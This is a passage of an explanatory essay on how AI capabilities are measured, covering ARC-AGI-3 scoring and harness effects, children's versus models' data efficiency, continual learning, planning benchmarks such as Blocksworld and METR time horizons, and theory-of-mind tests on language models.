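Chollet and Greg Kamradt, who runs the ARC Prize Foundation, announced the next change while models still scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2. Kamradt explained why in a 2025 talk, which AI Engineer summarises. He said developers were showing off models that played Pokémon, but the training data included text about Pokémon, so nobody could separate what a model learned while playing from what it had learned in training. He wanted to watch an agent learn a new skill.

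ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of original turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to try actions, see what happens, work out what counts as winning, and then win. Earlier versions provided all the examples at the start, but in this one the player has to gather information by playing.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each level is scored as

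(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, with more weight on later levels. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people who were playing the game for the first time. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Thinking costs nothing, because only actions that change the game count. The squaring punishes models that win by trying everything, and it also makes low scores hard to read. A score of 1% could come from a model that wins almost nothing or from a slow one that wins a good deal.

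The scoring rule also complicates the human baseline. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that somebody solved each one. But the rule compares players with the second-best of ten people, and an ordinary player is slower than that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rule makes a low figure inevitable.

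| Version | People | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 64% on average on the public evaluation tasks | 0% (GPT-3); 20% (2020 competition) | 96% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | About 60% on average; at least two people solved every task | 0% (GPT-4.5); 1–2% (o3) | 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Somebody solved every game; average tester about 48% by OpenAI's estimate | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

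Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was very slow at first. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models, respectively. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 soon scored 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September with two scores.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets too long, so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

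OpenAI had described the problem in July. After every action, the official harness discarded the reasoning that had led to it. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

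The same thing evidently held Astra back. Its better score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, because it didn't keep redoing its own thinking. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness. Constantin takes this as evidence that the software mattered more than the reasoning.

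Her headline is only half right, since some harnesses contain people's knowledge of the game and others don't. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built it a harness by hand, and 0% on a game it hadn't seen, so the people had done the learning. By contrast, ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as containing no strategies for any game. It gives the model back what the model itself had worked out.

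Which score to use therefore depends on the comparison. For comparing models with each other, Constantin is right to set Sol's 7.8% against Astra's 62.7%, because both come from the Standard harness. For comparing a model with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the human players could remember their earlier thinking and didn't have to start afresh after every move with only a few notes. Using the adapter follows Firestone's advice to level the conditions, and much of the gap closed when ARC Prize did so.

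Constantin and others have also criticised the way the higher score was repeated without its label. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers can't use the Provider Adapter, but ARC Prize says its open-source testing code covers both approaches and that it will publish both kinds of score from now on. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 achieved a nearly perfect score with the company's own harness. This is a vendor's report on its own product, and the result would need testing on unseen games before it could be treated as strong evidence.

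More fundamentally, the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken during the game, while Chollet's formula divides by everything a system brings to a task, including its training. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar puzzle games, some of its quick learning would come from experience that the score doesn't count. Human players have often played other video games too. Outsiders who don't know the training data can say that Astra learns these games with few actions, but not how intelligent it is by Chollet's definition.

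### What the critics made of Astra

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the release, Gary Marcus (2026) called the model pretty impressive and accepted that it looked like a genuine advance. He was most pleased that Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of it. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

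He had doubts about how robust the ability is, which he called the key question. He expected the system to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and to perform best where answers can be checked. He was also disappointed that OpenAI had revealed so little about how the system works.

Both sides of the argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn began can claim this result. A trained network produced the symbols, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no programmer gave it the rules of a symbolic system. But it did well by writing down reusable parts and combining them, which is how Fodor and Pylyshyn said thought must work. Marcus was right that such models help, but Astra's notes can't show whether they require special machinery.

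ARC Prize called Astra a step change and said that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It declined to call the model AGI, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date AGI to about this time. The games are small and predictable and each has a fixed goal, unlike most of life. Live Science reports that Astra scored the same as Sol on a broad index of other tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. So learning new puzzle games quickly didn't make Astra better at everything, as it might have if the games measured a single general ability.

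Chollet had already said in March that a rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026) reports that work on a fourth version had already begun that month and that the foundation planned a fifth. The foundation's view was that the field can declare AGI when nobody can find any more gaps to test. After Astra's result, ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and systems that improve themselves.

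### A child's words and a model's tokens

Even a system that learns a game in a few dozen moves may first have needed training on far more words than a person encounters in a lifetime. A 2017 study that recorded American families found that young children hear about 12,300 words from adults on an average day. At that rate, a child would hear just under 60 million words by age 13, and the usual upper estimate is 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times the upper estimate.

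The comparison favors the child in some ways. Llama 3 also learned programming, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old knows. Children also take in much more than words. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. But visual data can't be the whole explanation, because children who are born blind learn to talk nearly as well as others. Evolution has also prepared the child's brain for learning, whereas a network starts with random numbers. Part of a model's training may serve the same purpose as evolution, in which case comparing all of it with one childhood is unfair.

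In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Much of the text is speech to children, dialogue and simple books. In the first year, the best entries beat models trained on trillions of words in the organisers' tests, which mostly covered grammar and basic understanding. The winners changed the network's design. Many teams instead arranged the text from easy to hard, which mostly didn't help. In 2024, none of the entries that also learned from pictures beat the organisers' baseline models.

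So a network can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and the very large training sets must be needed mainly for other things, such as facts and problem-solving. However, the small models often went through the same text many times, which no child does. In 2025 the organisers limited them to ten passes. The original claim that networks need far more text than a person does to learn a language was too strong, but nobody has trained a model on 100 million words that can also do what a 13-year-old can do after hearing about as many.

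In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with the words spoken around him. The network matched a word such as "ball" to the right one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It learned a small part of what the child knew by then, but from about 1% of his waking hours.

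The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the difference lies in how children get their data. In her view, children find things out by experimenting, while language models pass on what people have already discovered, as writing and libraries do. In 2023 she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which goes with a compass, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. On problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and GPT-4 about 76%. The gap is real but small, and GPT-4 did far better than the older models in the study.

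Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, still distinguished children from AI in July. Astra's result seven weeks later is evidence against the part of her claim about exploration, since ARC-AGI-3 requires players to experiment. But Astra explored because someone had put it in a game and was scoring it, whereas toddlers explore without being asked, for example by emptying the kitchen cupboards.

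Some researchers blame the way developers train models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several who have left the large AI companies to try other approaches, even though there is little hard evidence that making models bigger has stopped working. Its author had to log 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence in Florida, while self-driving cars have needed millions of miles. But a teenager has had some 16 years of seeing and moving before those 50 hours, just as a trained language model has processed trillions of tokens before its first game. A fair comparison has to treat both kinds of preparation alike. People need far less language than models if we count from birth for people and from random initial weights for models, but the gap has become much smaller if we count only from the first sight of a new task, and Astra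 is ahead of most people on ARC-AGI-3.

### Learning that lasts

Continual learning is the capacity to go on learning from experience without losing what one learned earlier. It has become one of the capacities that sceptics most often say models lack. A model that has just mastered a game will have to learn it again the next day unless its harness saved something, because playing the game doesn't change the model's parameters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a widely read essay in June 2025 that models are often useful on their first day at a job but don't get better at it over the following months as an employee does.

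Continuing to train a network on new material can make it forget what it learned earlier. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first, because the new training changed the same parameters that stored the earlier sums. This loss is now known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers of language models limit it by mixing old material with new, but that requires a planned training run and can't be done after each conversation.

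In 2025 a team at MIT built SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage, writes study notes about it, and is then briefly trained on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers. The method raised the model's accuracy on questions about a passage, answered without the text available, from about 33% to 47%. When the model studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

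In late 2026, the usual ways of carrying learning forward still don't change a model's parameters. Of the two methods on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, one keeps the model's notes and the other keeps its reasoning. Chat assistants remember their users by similar means. Lasting changes to the parameters mostly come when a company releases a new model, which now happens often. thezvi was already reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by late November. A series of models can learn in this way even if no single model does, but a user who has spent a month explaining her firm's accounts to one model can't expect that information to carry over to the next.

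Whether notes count as learning depends on the definition. If continual learning means changing the parameters during use, then a system with fixed parameters lacks it by definition, and there is nothing to test. Chollet's definition is instead based on how efficiently a system gains new skill, wherever the skill is stored. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if a man with a failing memory always consults his notebook, the notebook may fairly count as part of his memory. By that standard, a model and its notes can learn together, and Astra's notes did help it get better at games it had never seen.

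Patel objects that notes can hold only what someone can put into words. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom tries once and then leaves written advice for the next. Nobody would learn to play that way. The case of the memory patient Henry Molaison supports his point. After brain surgery in 1953, Molaison could no longer form new memories of events. He still got better from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he believed he had never tried it before. He improved without remembering anything he could have written down. A model with a notebook, by contrast, retains only what it writes down. ARC-AGI-3 suits such a model well, because a line of shorthand can hold most of what a player needs to know about one of the test's games.

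## Planning

Most tests of planning provide the rules, the starting position and the goal, so the test-taker has to find only the steps in between. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) defines planning as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into a goal state. Because the tester supplies the goal, these tests don't measure the ability to choose one's own goals. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a player has to discover the rules and the goal before working out how to win.

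Planning means working out the steps to a goal, which is different from remembering the steps or carrying them out. Someone who makes dinner from a remembered recipe isn't planning it, because another cook worked out the steps. When researchers gave models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models only had to carry out the moves correctly.

General advice is also easy to mistake for a plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) give the example of a wedding plan that nobody intends to carry out. It might tell the couple to book a hall and a band, though nobody has checked that both are free on the same day. They distinguish knowing what the possible actions do from combining them so that no step interferes with another, and they doubt that language models can do the latter.

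### Writing one word at a time

Some critics thought language models can't plan because of how they write. Planning requires considering later steps before choosing the first, but a language model chooses one token at a time and can't take any back. It therefore seems to commit to the start of a text before working out how it will end.

In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), a paper better known for its praise of GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued that the model did well on tasks a writer can do bit by bit, but badly on tasks that need an idea of the whole first. They blamed next-word prediction. In one test, they asked GPT-4 for a short poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order, with both lines grammatical. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary first line, and its reversal was nonsense. A poet would have looked for a reversible line before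 writing anything. Writing out the intermediate steps could help, however. GPT-4 first said that there are 13 primes between 150 and 250, then listed them and corrected its answer to 18.

Kambhampati and colleagues based their argument on computation time. A network does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, however hard the question. But checking whether a theorem follows from a set of facts can take arbitrarily long, so a system that answers yes or no after a fixed amount of calculation can't work out the answer in every case. This holds for a model that has to answer at once. A model that writes a chain of thought can spend more tokens on a harder problem and abandon a bad start before giving its answer. Kambhampati's group replied in 2024 that this changes the prompt or the training. It does, but the model still produces one token at a time.

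Producing words one at a time is weak evidence that a language model can't plan, because it limits what the model outputs but not what it calculates before each word. People also speak one word at a time, and they often know how a sentence will end. To find out whether a model plans ahead, researchers have to examine its internal calculations.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example the first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Anthropic explains, the second line had to satisfy two constraints at once, since it had to rhyme and also make sense. A model without foresight might write most of the line and only then look for a rhyme. The researchers tested this in several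 steps:

1. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made of "features" that each respond to a recognisable idea, such as a particular word.
2. They looked at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active.
3. They suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point. The model now wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".
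4. They suppressed it again and added a feature for "green". The model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.
5. They made the same kind of change at other positions, and it had no effect on the ending.

Suppressing the planned word, "rabbit," made the model end the line with "habit" and drop the words "like a starving," which fit "rabbit" but not "habit." The model had therefore chosen its earlier words to suit a later one, which is impossible according to the argument from word order. It is unsurprising that training produces this ability, because anticipating the rhyme helps a model predict the words before it.

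Later studies found less foresight in other models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires an internal plan both to cause a later word and to shape the words before it. For example, a plan to write "accountant" must lead the model to write "an" first, not "a". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were better at this. The models often picked a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

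In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families of models. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. The Othello researchers had to rule out the same possibility, that a model holds information without using it. *What's the Plan?* reports changing the rhymes of many models by altering their internal activity. The two papers differ on how common foresight is and where in the network it happens. One clear case refutes the claim that no next-token predictor can look ahead, though choosing a rhyme a few words early is a very small plan.

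### Blocksworld and its disguise

Blocksworld problems need longer plans. A hand moves blocks one at a time on a table and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In an example from Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, the blue block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on blue. The plan has four steps:

1. Unstack the blue block from the orange block.
2. Put the blue block on the table.
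3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the blue block.

Planning gets harder when the parts of a goal interfere with each other. In a textbook case, block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is A on B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half of the goal but buries A under both of them. Moving C off A and putting A on B achieves the other half, but then B can't move until A comes off again. A planner has to move C to the table first, then B onto C, then A onto B.

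PlanBench, a benchmark built by Valmeekam's team, uses a program to check every plan, so a plan that sounds right but doesn't work gets no credit. A plan can still pass if it is longer than necessary. In one published example, GPT-4 took six steps instead of four because it moved a red block unnecessarily.

The team also tested whether models were recalling plans from text about Blocksworld, one of the oldest examples in AI. In Mystery Blocksworld they kept the rules but replaced the words with misleading ones, so "pick up" became "attack" and "put down" became "succumb". A planning program that uses only the rules does equally well on both versions.

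In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released early versions of o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared them with older models on 600 problems with three to five blocks each. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) added DeepSeek-R1 to the comparison. The table shows how many problems each system solved without being given a worked example.

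| System | Blocksworld (of 600) | Mystery Blocksworld (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 582 | 256 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (a planning program) | 600 | 600 |

The older models scored near zero on the Mystery version, which is good evidence that they weren't working from the rules. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when told how to translate the strange words back into ordinary ones. o1-preview did far better, and still solved 37.3% of the problems when random strings replaced the names, so it can't have been relying entirely on familiar words or on a leaked copy of the Mystery problems.

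It also solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and gave a full plan that couldn't work in 54%. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, whereas Fast Downward solved each one in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. The gap between the ordinary and disguised versions shows that familiar names helped the models. People would probably also find it harder to keep track of attacking and succumbing than of picking up and putting down, but Valmeekam and colleagues compared the models on the disguised problems with a program rather than with people.

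### "LLMs can't plan"

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, led the group behind most of these results. In their 2024 paper, he and his colleagues claimed that language models "cannot plan themselves". They reported that, on average across the kinds of problem they tested, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. They concluded that models were doing "approximate retrieval", meaning that they produced something close to plans in their training data.

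They also argued that models can't fix their own plans by criticising them. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 had to colour a network of points so that no two linked points shared a colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at finding them. Checking its own work made its results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct answer and went on to a wrong one. The group instead proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which the model suggests plans, an outside program checks them, and the model tries again using the program's criticisms.

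The word "cannot" goes beyond the evidence, which covers models from 2023 and early 2024. Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks in eight kinds of world, some with hundreds of blocks or passengers, and wrote them in the formal language that planning programs read. They compared the models, which had no tools, with LAMA, a strong classical planner that had 30 minutes per task.

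GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA solved 204. When random strings replaced all the names, LAMA was unaffected, but GPT-5 fell to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 155 to 146, though it wrote many more reasoning tokens. Some correct plans had more than 500 steps, and a single illegal step would have made them fail.

GPT-5 tied with LAMA overall because it did much better on two of the eight types of task, Spanner and Childsnack, where it solved 83 tasks to LAMA's 33. LAMA solved more tasks across the other six types, 171 to 122. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the end, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. The simple solution is to pick up every spanner on the way, but LAMA's estimate of its distance from the goal doesn't account for spanners being used up. GPT-5 may have recognised the type of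 problem from its training, since all eight types were public and only the individual tasks were new. Even so, it had to produce a working plan for each task.

In 2026 Corrêa's team revised the paper and added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245 of the tasks with their ordinary names and 231 with the names obscured. The best classical planner they tested solved 234. The models still have one advantage in this comparison, because they use vastly more computing than LAMA, which ran on a single processor core.

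Language models seem to plan much better when they write out intermediate steps. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tested planning under constraints in Bangla. The three reasoning configurations scored from 80.3% to 98.7%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the highest, while no configuration that answered directly scored above 30.9%. Seven configurations did worse than a program that always answers that no plan exists.

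An overall score can hide which part of planning has improved. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized open models 1,040 questions of eight kinds and looked for patterns in which ones each model got right. Two abilities explained the results better than one. The first is knowing whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is knowing which situations are reachable and what every successful plan has to pass through. Being strong at one doesn't make up for being weak at the other.

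Larger models that wrote out their reasoning did better at the first ability but barely better at the second. Giving models files to record dead ends and places they had already visited mostly didn't help either. The second ability is closer to what people mean by looking ahead, so the result gives Kambhampati some support. But none of these models had more than 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

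### What Kambhampati kept

When o1 came out, Kambhampati's group said it was a fundamentally different kind of system from earlier language models, apparently trained to be an "approximate reasoner". On that view, o1 was not evidence against their claim about ordinary language models. By the spring of 2025 they were stressing how little had changed, noting that R1, whose design was public, had the same architecture as other language models and differed only in its training.

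They now described reasoning models as "better generators", which guess correctly more often but still need an outside checker. They said that a program checks many attempts during training, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model absorbs some of the results of checking, a process they call compiling reasoning into retrieval. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati said "We are in wondrous times" but also "There is no extra magic". His working hypothesis was still that the models do approximate retrieval, with an "inference horizon" beyond which they can no longer follow the steps.

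So Kambhampati stopped arguing that all such models fail at planning but kept his account of how they produce answers, a position that has become harder to state consistently. If reasoning models are language models with more training, then some language models do find plans by themselves, and the 2024 claim was right about GPT-4 but wrong about language models in general. "Retrieval" is also a strange word for producing a 500-step plan for a task that researchers have just generated. The model may well retrieve small pieces or a general strategy and then fit them together so that no step spoils another, but Kambhampati's own 2024 paper called that second step planning.

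His practical advice to use a checking program holds up better. A checker can guarantee that a plan will work, which even the best models can't do. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found that adding a checker to o1 also helped it solve more problems.

In 2023, Bubeck blamed next-word prediction for GPT-4's lack of foresight. He now works at OpenAI, and he told Quanta that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". He called the Apple team's results wrong and attributed them to a training quirk that he says is gone from models since GPT-5.5. He offered no new test of the puzzles, though he thought it would be interesting to repeat them.

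### Tasks that take people hours

A Blocksworld plan can have hundreds of steps, but a full description of that world fits on a page. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses software and research tasks that resemble actual work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here is the time the task takes people with the relevant expertise. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time.

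Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

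In January, METR (2026) published estimates from a new set of tasks that put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least 270 times GPT-4's horizon. A correction in March had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with that increase.

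METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR can then tell that the horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 60.

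The tasks are also nearly all about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and using everyday computer programs, because AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. Much of the data for these areas was less robust.

### Planning or trial and error

In PlanBench, a model has to write the whole plan before any step is carried out, but in a software task it can run its code, read the error message and try something else. METR's researchers think models can complete longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and adapt better to mistakes, along with being better at logical reasoning and using tools.

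A model that got better at correcting its mistakes could complete much longer tasks without getting any better at looking ahead. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single mistake makes the task fail, the model finishes about 37% of the time. If it notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, it finishes about 90% of the time.

Trial and error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A large program can be changed in far too many ways to try them at random, and a bad early decision, such as storing the data in the wrong form, may cause no error until much later. A model needs some idea of where a change will lead in order to choose sensible things to try. It may also recall how other programmers organised similar projects.

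The people whose times METR uses could, like the models, run their code and fix their mistakes, so the comparison is fair as a measure of getting work done. But it doesn't isolate planning in either people or models. A test that did would have to penalize mistakes, as ARC-AGI-3 does by counting actions, or make them impossible to undo. Without such a test, a long time horizon is weak evidence that a model can be trusted with a job in which the first mistake is final, such as moving a company's only copy of its records.

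## Understanding what other people think

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the capacity to attribute beliefs, wishes and aims to other people and to use these to predict what they will do. Some definitions also include knowledge of one's own mental states. People use this capacity when their plans depend on what others know and want. Anyone organising a surprise party, for example, has to keep the guest of honour believing something false. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in an article that asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

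The best-known test comes from a 1983 study of children by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Here is a version that researchers have given to language models:

1. John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school.
2. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box, closes it and leaves.
3. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. Where will he look?

In one test, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box without John knowing, and a child is asked where John will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because John still thinks the cat is there. The test uses a false belief because a child could otherwise answer correctly just by saying where the cat is, without thinking about John. Many three-year-olds say John will look in the box. Most children answer correctly within the next two or three years.

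### Forty stories about false beliefs

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested a series of models on 40 false-belief tasks. The 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, the January 2022 version 70%, GPT-3.5 90%, and GPT-4 95%. Nobody had trained the models for this. Kosinski suggested that the ability had appeared as a by-product of learning language, since text is full of people who believe different things and a model that keeps track of those beliefs will make better predictions.

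However, a model could have passed by assuming that the main character is always wrong. After criticism from reviewers, Kosinski changed the stories and added controls. The version published in 2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, adds three stories to each task in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Mark phones John to tell him about the move. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, with the basket and the box swapped. To solve one task, a model has to say both where the cat is and where John will look in all eight stories, which takes 16 correct answers. The share of tasks solved fell to 20% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for GPT-4.

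Some of that fall comes from the stricter scoring. A model that got each question right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 44% of the tasks. The scoring also complicates Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds, because he took the children's average from a review of 178 earlier studies, which typically scored children less strictly.

### The transparent bag

Within weeks of Kosinski's first version, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He started from stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made small changes that removed the reason for a false belief, but GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving the old answer.

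| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

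Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but completely fails at 213 × 261. We would suspect that it had memorised the easy answers, not that it was 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply, because a general method would work on the hard problem too.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few examples aren't enough to estimate how often a model fails. He also thought the failures might have other causes. A model may get the transparent bag wrong because it doesn't understand transparency, just as a poor child may fail an intelligence test because she has never heard of a regatta.

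His reply points to a double standard, since psychologists don't usually judge people by their worst answers. When young children fail a false-belief test, researchers ask whether it demanded too much of other abilities, and simpler versions have revealed some understanding in children who fail the usual one. Adults also make mistakes on Ullman's stories. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 757 people given altered stories of this kind failed on half of the alterations. The models did worse, but Ullman had assumed that the changes would be trivial for people.

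Ullman's multiplication example is still useful because a failure can reveal a shortcut that an average hides. But one has to know which ability failed. To find out, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time. They concluded that models often missed the common-sense step that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared when Pi and colleagues spelled such steps out. This narrows the failure but doesn't completely excuse it, since knowing that people learn by looking is arguably part of understanding minds.

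### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

Strachan and colleagues also compared models with people on five kinds of test: false beliefs, irony, hints, stories about things like misdirection, and faux pas, in which someone gives offence without realising it. They tested 250 people in this part of the study and wrote new items for every test that was already public. People and models both scored almost perfectly on false beliefs, and GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and the stories.

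GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 answered that the story didn't make this clear. The GPT models answered that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses.

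The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to work out what Lisa knew, it might see several possibilities but be unable to choose between them, or it might know the most likely answer but be too cautious to commit to it. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right, which supports the third explanation. The researchers suspect the caution came from training meant to stop the model from making things up. GPT-4's first answer was literally true, since the story never says what Lisa knew.

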